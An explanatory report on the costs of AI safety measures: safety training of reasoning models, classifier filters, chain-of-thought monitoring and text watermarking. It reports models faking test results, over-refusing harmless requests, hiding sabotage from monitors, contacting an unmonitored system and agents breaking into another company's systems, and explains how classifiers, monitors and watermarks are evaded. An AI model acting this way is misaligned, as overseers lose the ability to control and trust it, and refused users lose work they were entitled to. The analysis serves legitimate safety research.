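Sun and colleagues changed the training procedure as well as the examples, using reinforcement learning with separate rewards for recognizing danger in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering safe and useful advice. They trained the model on ordinary reasoning problems at the same time.

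At each step, the procedure calculates which small change in the weights would most improve safety, *s*, and which would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the two changes conflict, so that their product *s*·*r* is negative, it removes the part of *s* that works against *r*:

*s′* = *s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*

Suppose a model has only two weights. The best change for reasoning is (1, 0), which raises the first weight by 1, and the best change for safety is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so the formula gives *s′* = (0, 2). The result keeps the safety change to the second weight, which doesn't affect reasoning, and drops the change to the first, which would have undone the reasoning improvement.

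Sun and colleagues prove that this keeps the tax small if each step is small enough. The proof covers only the kinds of reasoning problems used in training, so the model could still get worse at other tasks. They tested the method on three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and on the full R1, which has 671 billion weights. The small models' score is their average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, while R1's is its result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

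| Billions of weights | Score before | Score after | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.9 | 47.4 | 0 |
| 7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 points |
| 14 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 0 |
| 671 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 1.3 points |

These taxes are far below the 39.3 points that s1.1-7B lost, and the models became much safer. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on the safety tests rose from 44 to 93. But the claim that the method "effectively" eliminates the tax is too strong. The same model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, which would matter to a company selling a coding assistant. Small gains in mathematics and general knowledge almost offset this loss in the average.

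The same model also refused 47.7% of harmless requests on three tests of over-refusal after safety training, up from 4.7% before. Extra training on harmless requests brought this down to 22.3% but slightly lowered the safety scores. The tests use requests that are easy to mistake for harmful ones, so ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals from either safety-trained version. The 64.8 in the table appears to belong to the version that refused 47.7%, because the mathematics, coding and safety scores match that version's. Sun and colleagues' main results do not give reasoning scores for the version that refused less.

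### How much commercial developers lose

The largest losses came from the crudest training. Huang and colleagues trained a model to imitate a thousand examples, and they warned that their results might not apply to reinforcement learning, which large developers use. Sun and colleagues' comparisons support the warning. Two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by three to four points and the 14-billion-parameter model's by about one point. A developer with experienced staff and plenty of computing power should therefore expect an alignment tax of a few points at most on the tests researchers have used so far.

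Even the large losses are uncertain. Xie and colleagues repeated Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal training on s1.1-32B with the same number of examples and passes. Accuracy on a general mathematics test fell by 42.8 points in the original study and by 18.2 in the repeat, although Tiansheng Huang worked on both. The two teams probably ran or scored the test differently. A developer could reach opposite conclusions about whether to use DirectRefusal from these two figures.

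A small loss can matter when competitors have similar scores. R1 scored 86.6 on MMLU before its safety training, about a point above Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, at 85.4. Afterwards it scored 85.3, just below Sonnet 4. Customers are unlikely to notice a one-point difference on a general knowledge test, but companies advertise their rankings and investors read them.

Strong reasoning and reliable refusal can go together in commercial models. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that three large commercial models gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of harmful test requests. Two open reasoning models with 1.5 billion weights did so more than half of the time. These results don't show how much reasoning ability the commercial models lost to safety training. Measuring that tax requires comparing the same model's scores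 before and after the training, and outsiders can test only the finished product.

According to Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek described a final stage of R1's training that was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while also improving its reasoning. Yet security researchers at Cisco reported that automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded against R1 every time. DeepSeek may have kept safety training light to protect R1's reasoning, or it may have had little interest in safety or too little time, and outsiders can't tell which from the jailbreak results.

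### When capability training removes safety

Reasoning training can also make a model less safe. In Huang and colleagues' first table, it raised Qwen's rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%, before any training on safety examples. Two other reasoning models built from Qwen had smaller increases.

Comparisons like these mix the effects of reasoning and new training data. Latif and colleagues avoided this by using Qwen3, a family of models whose users can turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. They gave four sizes of Qwen3 the same harmful requests in both modes.

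| Qwen3 size (billions of weights) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The difference for the largest model was small enough to be due to chance. When Latif and colleagues also counted harmful content in the chain of thought, the increase was clear at all four model sizes, ranging from 5 to 13 points. A model can refuse in its final answer after writing out the dangerous details in its reasoning, where users of open models can read them.

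Safety can also change at each stage of training. The developers of the OLMo 3 models publish versions from several stages. On one safety test, the original pretrained model gave unsafe answers 35.4% of the time. The version without extended reasoning did so 4.8% of the time after an early stage of training and 9.8% at the end. The final reasoning version reached 15.3%, so later training reversed only part of the earlier improvement. The stages used different data, and Latif and colleagues caution against attributing the increase to reasoning alone.

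There is also evidence that reasoning can make models safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study comparing 32 open models, found that the three most resistant to attack were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. Li and colleagues credit the models' ability to reflect on their answers before giving them. But models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers were consistently less safe than the models they started from. Li and colleagues also suggest that differences between model families reflect how much each developer invested in safety. That seems the better explanation for the top three, since Latif and colleagues found more unsafe answers when they turned reasoning on and changed nothing else.

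Developers can repair some of the damage afterwards. Latif and colleagues worked on VibeThinker-3B, a small open reasoning model trained from a version of Qwen. In each round, they made 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scored each copy's responses to 30 prompts, and moved the model's weights towards the copies that did best. They also pulled the weights back towards their starting values, which limits forgetting much as Lin and colleagues' averaging does.

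Safety training reduced VibeThinker's unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the 10.5% of the Qwen model it was built from. Afterwards, it solved one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the same commercial AI model scored both the training and the main safety test. Latif and colleagues did not measure over-refusal properly, so they may have missed an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

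Safety training is a recurring expense because it needs repairs. Anyone can download an open model, train it further for mathematics or coding, and publish the result, and each round of training may undo some of the original developer's safety work. Repairing VibeThinker took 90,000 responses, written by the model and scored by a commercial AI model. That may be a small expense for a large company, but a volunteer who wants a better mathematics model gains nothing from the repair and ends up with a model that gives one fewer correct answer.

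## What filters and monitoring cost

A developer can use a safety classifier to check a model's conversations instead of changing the model's weights. This avoids the forgetting that safety training causes, but it requires extra computing and wrongly blocks some requests.

A typical system checks a conversation at two points. An input classifier estimates how likely the user's message is to be a request for something dangerous, and the system refuses the request if the estimate is above a threshold. An output classifier checks the answer while the main model is still writing it, and cuts it off if the estimated likelihood of dangerous content rises too high. Users can therefore start reading without waiting for the whole answer to be checked.

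The developer chooses the classifier's threshold, which sets the balance between missing dangerous requests and blocking harmless ones. Suppose ten of 10,000 requests are dangerous. A strict threshold might block nine of the ten along with 100 harmless requests, while a looser one might block six of the ten and only five harmless requests. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but it is often a larger model that uses more computing power.

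Overly cautious filters can drive customers away. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike compared DALL·E 2 with Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, two rival image generators that launched with fewer safety restrictions and became more widely used. He cautioned that this was "only correlation", because the products differed in other ways. Stable Diffusion, for instance, was free to download and run on a home computer, which would have attracted users regardless of DALL·E 2's restrictions. The comparison is consistent with restrictions driving customers away, but it doesn't show how many DALL·E 2 lost because of them.

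### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the cost of its filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes classifiers that stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes many examples of both kinds, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the list and generate new examples.

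The researchers' prototype gave strong protection but was too restrictive for any company to use. To test it, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours in total, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

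Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version by basing the classifiers on a smaller model, greatly expanding the list of permitted content and resetting the thresholds. They tested it only on the topic of chemical weapons. In an automated test, 86% of jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% succeeded with them. The computing used to answer users, called inference, rose by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic's public summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers*, described this rise as not statistically significant.

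The human testers therefore spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic, not the later version with low overhead. The 0.38-point figure also covers only one kind of weapon. A version that combined the improved method with the prototype's broader list, which covered all four kinds, refused about 1.74% of traffic.

Refusals increased more noticeably for Claude users with chemistry questions than for others. A chemistry teacher might therefore find Claude much more annoying than the average increase suggests, while a novelist would probably never notice the filter.

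Computing was the larger cost. A company that spends $1 billion a year on inference would pay $237 million more if that cost rose by 23.7%. The increase is more than twice the 10% that Leike thought might be too much, and businesses that connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API) can easily switch to another developer.

### The second generation

A year later, Anthropic's researchers reported a cheaper system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). They acknowledged that the earlier costs had made the classifiers less practical to deploy, and they made three changes.

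They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. This improved protection but used 50% more computing power. They then put a small classifier in front, which checks everything and passes only suspicious conversations to the larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

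Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. The probe takes the many internal numbers a model calculates at each step as it writes, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds up the results to score how harmful the conversation looks. Because the model has already calculated those numbers, the probe adds almost no work. For Gemma 3, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

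In the finished system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

| System | Computing, with the earlier system as 100 | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier reading question and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
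| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The 3.5 in the last row means that the new system uses 3.5% as much computing as the earlier classifiers, not that it adds 3.5% to the computing needed to run Claude. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% for a system protecting Claude Opus 4.0. This is roughly consistent with taking 3.5% of the original 23.7%, which gives 0.8%. The two figures can't match exactly because the "earlier system" in the table is a later variant of the one that Sharma and colleagues measured.

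Even the 1% figure depends on the model, because a classifier that uses a fixed amount of computing adds a larger percentage to the cost of a small, cheap model than to that of a large one. But for the company that spends $1 billion a year on inference, the extra cost has fallen from $237 million to about $10 million, and few companies would lose customers over a 1% increase in cost.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic described the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38 points of January 2025, but the drop is only about 32% from the earlier system in the table, which refused 0.073% of requests. Two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one, so Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in return for much less computation and better protection. The 0.05% includes every request that the system flagged, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

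Anthropic tested the final system with more than 1,700 hours of human effort and about 198,000 attempts to break it. The testers found one serious weakness, a technique that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and no technique that worked on all eight. If the new system were no better than the earlier one, they would have expected to find about four serious weaknesses, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The new system is therefore probably better, though the evidence is not overwhelming. Specialists working outside Anthropic's reward program had broken the previous design (the third row of the table) with techniques that worked on all the questions.

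By January 2026, Anthropic was using the final system to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. No law appears to have prompted this work, which Sharma and colleagues described as part of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic made that commitment before the researchers spent a year finding a cheaper way to keep it. Low cost alone therefore can't explain why the company adopted classifiers, though it may explain why it could use them on so much of its traffic.

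### Filters at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a similar design. Cunningham and colleagues noted that by 2025 it had a light filter that looked for dangerous topics and passed some conversations to a check that used more compute. So OpenAI doesn't seem to have copied the two-stage idea from Anthropic's 2026 system. With GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, after Anthropic had published its own probes.

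OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released that September with the company's most capable public model, describes how the company currently filters answers. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a model trained to apply OpenAI's safety rules decides whether to block the answer. In some higher-risk uses, a classifier monitors the main model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through for another check.

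SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent biological catastrophes, tested Astra with these safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. The requests were about biology, so Astra should refuse a much smaller share of ordinary customers' harmless requests.

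Two days before the release, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some that did not appear to involve cybersecurity. It predicted "more friction than we ultimately intend" at first. It planned to give selected users looser limits and access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities.

Anthropic and OpenAI now run similar filters, so a customer who leaves one for the other may not escape them. This lowers *g*, the sales each company risks by filtering. But the filters work only where the developer runs the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a classifier, so a customer whose work the filters keep blocking can still switch to an open model.

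### Reading a model's reasoning

A filter for dangerous topics does little to stop an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. To catch this, a developer can have a second model read the agent's chain of thought along with its actions, since actions alone can be ambiguous. If an agent does badly on a safety test, it is hard to tell from the result alone whether it failed on purpose.

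Running the monitor and checking its alarms both take computing power. If a company monitors a million tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, someone or something has to review 1,000 false alarms a day.

Monitoring can also lead a developer to give up useful training. Suppose a coding agent writes in its chain of thought that it will fake a test result. If the developer penalizes such thoughts during reinforcement learning, the agent might stop faking results. It might also learn to fake them without writing about it, and then the monitor would lose its best evidence. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed that developers avoid putting strong pressure on the chain of thought in training. They called the improvement that developers give up as a result a "monitorability tax".

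This tax is hard to measure because a developer would have to train the same model both ways and compare the results. There is also a simpler trade-off between readability and price. OpenAI reports that monitors generally work better when a model writes a longer chain of thought, but a model that reasons briefly is easier to sell because customers generally want quick, cheap answers.

### Monitoring after GPT-6 Astra

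With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring and found less to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the company would monitor all outside use of Astra in which the model uses tools, for example to run code or browse the web, much as it had been doing with internal use. The company described the computing cost as "significant" but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's 1%.

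The monitor runs alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait for it. If the monitor detects a serious problem, it can pause or end the conversation, but some harm may already have happened. OpenAI says the system respects its zero-data-retention contracts, so it avoids the complaint that businesses made about Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI does not use the monitor in one of its APIs, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. In some uses of another API, the monitor can send an alert but can't stop the agent.

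OpenAI reported that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Astra tended to write less reasoning, and sometimes none, so there was less evidence of what it was doing. It could also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning first.

Another test measured how well models could control their own reasoning. The researchers gave them ordinary questions along with instructions about the chain of thought, such as to alternate capital and lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. At the same length, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and an older model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, in only 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning in this way might also keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

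OpenAI then told Astra to carry out sabotage in a simulated copy of the company's own systems and to hide it from the monitors. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought missed far more than monitors that also saw the actions. The researchers tuned one monitor that saw everything to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, and it missed almost nothing. Astra had some success against the system OpenAI actually uses, which has to be more selective because its most urgent alerts summon the security team. False alarms from the monitor that missed the least would therefore be expensive to handle.

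The loss of readability does not seem to have come from direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which developers avoid when they accept the monitorability tax. OpenAI was "fairly confident" that it had put no significant pressure of this kind on Astra. Astra nevertheless became better at controlling its reasoning as reinforcement learning went on, and the company was still investigating why. If OpenAI is right, a developer can accept the monitorability tax and still lose much of the benefit.

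OpenAI released Astra because its tests suggested that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on the discussion site LessWrong, accepted that monitoring was wider but expected it to be less effective. It also argued that a model good at noticing tests and evading monitors would look well behaved whether or not it was. The tests cannot settle whether Astra is well behaved, because a lower rate of detected misbehavior would be expected either way.

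OpenAI has committed not to accept further loss of monitorability beyond a limit it hasn't published, unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. So far, it has been willing to pay for a great deal of extra computing to monitor Astra, but it has not held back any model for having reasoning that was hard to read.

### Spending heavily on a few risky tasks

One argument, from June 2026, is that competition rules out expensive safeguards only if developers apply them to everything. A developer could have several models check an action before it happens, or give the job to a slower model that it has tested far more heavily. If this costs 100 times as much as usual but applies to only 0.1% of actions, the formula for extra computing gives

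*T* = *p* × (*N* − 1) = 0.001 × 99 = 9.9%

The developer pays about 10% more overall. With a cost of this size on 1% of actions, it would pay 99% more.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes the developer already knows which actions are dangerous. Suppose 1,000 of a million actions are dangerous, and a screening system catches 900 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 50,850 actions in total. Spending 100 times the usual amount on each flagged action adds about 500% to the total cost, and the 100 dangerous actions the system missed get no extra protection. The extra cost would stay near 10% only if the system wrongly flagged no more than about one harmless action in 10,000.

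Anthropic's classifiers suggest that this may be possible for some dangers. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, and applying a 100-fold safeguard to all of that would add about 545%, which is far too much. The larger classifier reduces the share to 0.05% of traffic, and applying the safeguard to that would add about 5%. But Anthropic can list what counts as help with a chemical weapon, and has spent years improving classifiers that recognize it.

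Cybersecurity is harder to divide up in this way, because defenders and attackers often need the same techniques. OpenAI also points out that someone can combine individually permissible steps from separate sessions, accounts and products into a harmful operation. In that case, no single action belongs in the most dangerous 0.1%.

Misbehavior by the model itself is harder still to locate. In one simulated test, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored system while continuing its legitimate work, and described the change as a limited test. All of this was visible to the monitor, which did not rate it suspicious enough to flag. A developer that reserved its best safeguards for actions that looked dangerous would have missed it too. OpenAI monitors a much broader category, any use of tools.

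Customers could do some of the sorting themselves if developers offered a much safer agent at a much higher price. A company moving its main database would have good reason to pay for the safer agent, since it would bear the loss if an agent deleted data. But someone who wants help with a weapon would choose the cheaper agent.

A more promising approach is to arrange the work so that dangerous actions can happen in only a few places. Companies already do this with money by giving only a few trusted employees access to the bank account. An AI developer could similarly let only its most trusted agents change the code that trains new models or act on computers outside a closed test environment. The developer would have to make sure that these barriers held, which is also difficult, but it would not have to predict which of a million actions was dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents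 taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by strengthening its monitoring and the isolation of its training systems.

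## Text watermarks before and after a legal requirement

Text watermarks are a good test of whether developers adopt a safety measure simply because it costs little. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that readers can't see but a detector can find. It could help a teacher check an essay, or a regulator estimate how much of the writing on a social network comes from chatbots. Watermarking needs hardly any computing, unlike the monitoring that OpenAI runs on GPT-6 Astra. Google added a watermark to its Gemini chatbot in 2024, when no law required one. OpenAI had a working method by about 2023 but did not use it in ChatGPT until late 2026, weeks before a European deadline.

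### How a watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that could come next, then picks one partly at random. After "today the weather is", for instance, the candidates might include "warm" and "cool". Either word would fit, so the developer can influence the choice without making the sentence worse.

*An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) summarizes a watermark design that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. For each new token, software divides the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list and slightly raises the odds of every green token. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine the lists, so no word is always green. A detector with the same key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

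Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step. A person who has never seen the lists will pick green tokens about half of the time. If a text has *T* tokens and *G* of them are green, the detector can calculate

*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / (√*T*/2)

which compares the number of extra green tokens with the variation to expect by chance. If the watermark raises the green share to 60%, a text of 400 tokens has about 240 green ones, and *z* is 4. Human writing reaches that score about three times in 100,000. A text of 200 tokens with the same watermark has a *z* of only 2.8, which human writing reaches about once in 400 times. Short texts are therefore harder to identify.

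The method also works badly on predictable text. After "The capital of France is", only one word fits, so the developer has no word choice to influence. Computer code and mathematics contain many such passages.

### Google's test on live answers

Google DeepMind's text watermark is called SynthID-Text. Google built it into Gemini in 2024, in what the company's researchers believed was the first large-scale use of a watermark for generated text. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* reported in October 2024 that the researchers had compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini answers, some with the watermark and some without. Users did not notice a difference in quality or usefulness. Google then released the tool as open source, so other developers could use it with their own keys.

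With 20 million answers, even a modest loss of quality should have changed the ratings. But users rated the answers, not the watermarking policy, so the test could not show whether people would avoid a chatbot because they knew its text was traceable.

Google's decision was voluntary, although a legal requirement was coming. The European Union's AI Act, which requires AI-generated content to be marked, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and gave companies two years before that duty applied. Google, OpenAI, Meta and others had also promised in 2023 to develop tools for detecting AI-generated text. Since Google and OpenAI had made the same promise and faced the same law, neither the promise nor the law can explain why only Google went ahead.

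### Why OpenAI held back

OpenAI's method came from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worked on safety at the company for two years. He announced at the end of 2022 that the company would publish a fuller account within months, but none appeared. In August 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that the company had been debating it for about two. The newspaper reported that the method was 99.9% effective given enough text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024).

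*There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes the newspaper's account of two surveys OpenAI carried out in April 2023. In the first, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, 69% of ChatGPT users expected detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

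That last question describes the two-developer game when only one developer adopts. If those users had reduced their use by a fifth, ChatGPT would have lost about 6% of its traffic. People don't always do what they tell a survey, so the real loss might have been much smaller, but OpenAI had to decide based on the loss it expected. With a *c* close to 0, an *a* of 1 and a *g* of 4, a developer in the game would leave the watermark out. Willison concluded that watermarking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage while other capable chatbots had no watermark.

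OpenAI gave different reasons in an update to an earlier blog post, made after the newspaper's report and quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. The watermark survived paraphrasing, OpenAI wrote, but people could remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. This made the watermark "trivial to circumvention by bad actors". OpenAI also worried that detection would stigmatize AI as a writing aid for people whose first language isn't English. Even a detector that wrongly flags only one human text in 1,000 will flag 1,000 in every million.

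These objections are sound, and they are compatible with the 99.9% figure, which presumably describes undisguised text. But Tweakers' *OpenAI heeft tool om AI-teksten van watermerk te voorzien* pointed out that the update did not mention the survey. The objections also applied to Google's watermark, which was less reliable on rewritten or translated text, and Google used it anyway.

Google may have had less to lose than OpenAI from watermarking. Students have reason to worry about a watermark only if their teachers can run the detector, and OpenAI's staff had discussed giving theirs to educators. ChatGPT was also the chatbot people most associated with homework. If users who wanted untraceable essays left Gemini, Google would lose a small part of a very large business. This doesn't prove that Google reasoned this way, but it would explain why the two companies made opposite choices when watermarking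 had similar technical drawbacks for both.

In June 2024, OpenAI staff discussed the watermark again and decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They wanted a plan by that autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on the subject, because without one the company risked its "credibility as responsible actors".

### Marking text by law

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark text, images, audio and video so that software can recognize them as AI-generated. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules also cover companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it, according to *EU rules requiring labels on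 AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026).

In the two-developer game, the law added a penalty *F*. It also lowered *g* in Europe, because Claude and Gemini had to have watermarks too, so a customer in Paris who disliked ChatGPT's had less reason to switch.

Anthropic and OpenAI both complied by watermarking text, but Anthropic did so much more widely. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* states that every Claude model launched on or after 2 August 2026 marks its text worldwide, including when other companies build software on it or access it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic builds the mark into the model, so customers can't avoid it by choosing a different Claude product.

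Anthropic's worldwide watermark is only partly evidence of voluntary adoption. Somebody in New York may use Claude to write a report for a client in Brussels, so marking everything is a simple way to comply. Інше ТВ's *OpenAI впроваджує невидимі водяні знаки у ChatGPT* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Anthropic based its watermark on the method Google had made public. If so, Anthropic also had little development work to do.

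InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* found that Anthropic's watermark did not make Claude slower or more expensive. Some people still disliked it. Within hours, programmers were sharing tools to remove such marks, and one tool received thousands of endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in less than a day. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that people also complained that watermarking makes AI writing worse, a claim experts rejected. A developer can lose customers over such a belief even if it is false.

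OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. It planned to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex on every subscription plan, but only in the EU. API developers anywhere in the world can turn the watermark on for some models, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and said that views about their benefits were still developing.

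Quality was not the obstacle to watermarking text. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026), OpenAI said that watermarking had not affected how capable or fast its models were, or how their answers read. These are the company's own tests, but they agree with Google's result from two years earlier, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to play down a drawback of something it was doing reluctantly.

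The timing also suggests reluctance. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the new duty had begun, but did not announce a text watermark until October. It seems to have treated ChatGPT as an existing system with a deadline in December. Anthropic, whose chatbot was also on the market before August, chose to mark new models from launch.

OpenAI had activated its watermark in ChatGPT by the deadline. Clubic's *L'UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA* dates this to November, citing the newspaper *Le Monde*. Clubic also reported on 2 December that Anthropic was still preparing the watermark for its older models. If so, Anthropic had marked text in places where OpenAI saw no need to, but had not finished the work due that day.

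The expected penalty may be much lower than €600 million, because regulators would first have to decide which watermarks are good enough. Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.'s New Rules* reported that the law sets no clear standard for this. Enforcement is also uneven. Sweden's telecommunications regulator was assigned to check the marks only until the end of 2026, according to Dagens PS's *2 december*, and the instructions for the agency that replaces it don't mention supervision under the AI Act. OpenAI complied anyway, perhaps because it cost little and the law also applied to its competitors.

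### How well the mark survives

TextGrain lets the developer choose how much of the unpredictability in a model's word choices to use for the watermark and how much to leave as ordinary variety in the writing. OpenAI set its detector to flag about 1% of texts that have no watermark. The table gives the results Desmarais reported. The figures for edited text come from a separate test, so the unedited passages in that test have a slightly different rate.

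| Passage written by an OpenAI model | Watermark detected |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens (about 150 words), unedited | about 80% |
| 400 tokens (about 300 words), unedited | about 95% |
| 400 tokens in the editing test, before any changes | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced by synonyms | 17% |

A small edit does a lot of damage because the watermark at each position depends on the tokens before it, so one new word can disturb several positions. Results for mathematics were much worse.

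Suppose a group of schools checks 10,000 essays, 500 of them copied from ChatGPT. If nobody edited the essays, a detector with these error rates would catch about 475 of the 500 and wrongly accuse about 95 of the other 9,500 students. One accusation in six would be false. If all 500 students replaced a quarter of the words with synonyms, the detector would catch only 85 of them and still accuse 95 innocent students, so most accusations would be false. Among the surveyed ChatGPT users, 69% had feared false accusations. OpenAI initially restricted its detector to approved researchers and expert organizations, which prevents such accusations but also keeps teachers from using it.

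Whether the loss of quality stays negligible depends partly on how strong a watermark the developer wants. Using more of the budget would make textGrain's watermark easier to detect but reduce variety. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight watermarking methods on seven kinds of task and found that easier detection involved trade-offs and that the methods struggled to work equally well on predictable and unpredictable text. A law that required watermarks to survive heavy editing might therefore impose a real performance tax, which Article 50 has not done so far.

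### Images

OpenAI was much quicker to mark images. By August 2024, when it was holding back its text watermark, it was already adding signed metadata to images from DALL·E 3, its image generator at the time, to record their origin. The metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, and taking a screenshot removes it. In May 2026 OpenAI added Google's SynthID watermark, which invisibly changes the image itself and can survive some editing. AI Brief's *OpenAI adds SynthID and C2PA signals to generated images* (2026) also reported a preview of a public tool for checking images.

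OpenAI added SynthID less than three months before Article 50 took effect, so it may have been preparing for the law. The metadata is better evidence of voluntary adoption, because OpenAI added it more than two years before the law required any marking. Both marks are technically easy to add, and so is a text watermark, so OpenAI must have had some other reason for treating images and text differently.

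Customers probably object less to watermarks on images than on text. Few people hand in a generated picture as homework, and a business that uses one in an advertisement seldom needs to hide where it came from. The benefits of marking images may also be larger. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was concentrating on images, audio and video because it considered them riskier than text. A fake photograph of a politician can do damage within hours, and the company whose tool produced it would face awkward questions. In the game, images probably have both a lower *g* and a higher *a* than text, so the comparison can't show which mattered more.

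### Weak benefits as a rival explanation

OpenAI may have withheld its text watermark because the watermark would have done little good, rather than because the company feared losing customers. A student who knows about the watermark can remove it in a minute or use an open model without one. Watermarked text may also be a person's own work, since people ask chatbots to proofread and translate their writing. Ball (2026) adds in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most people have no access to the detectors, so they learn nothing from the marks.

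The EU-only rollout gives this explanation some support. Nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. By October 2026 both Gemini and new Claude models had one, leaving those users fewer obvious alternatives, although some other chatbots and open models remained unmarked. The risk of losing users to competitors should therefore have become a weaker reason not to watermark, but OpenAI still chose not to mark text by default outside Europe. This suggests that it may have had other reasons.

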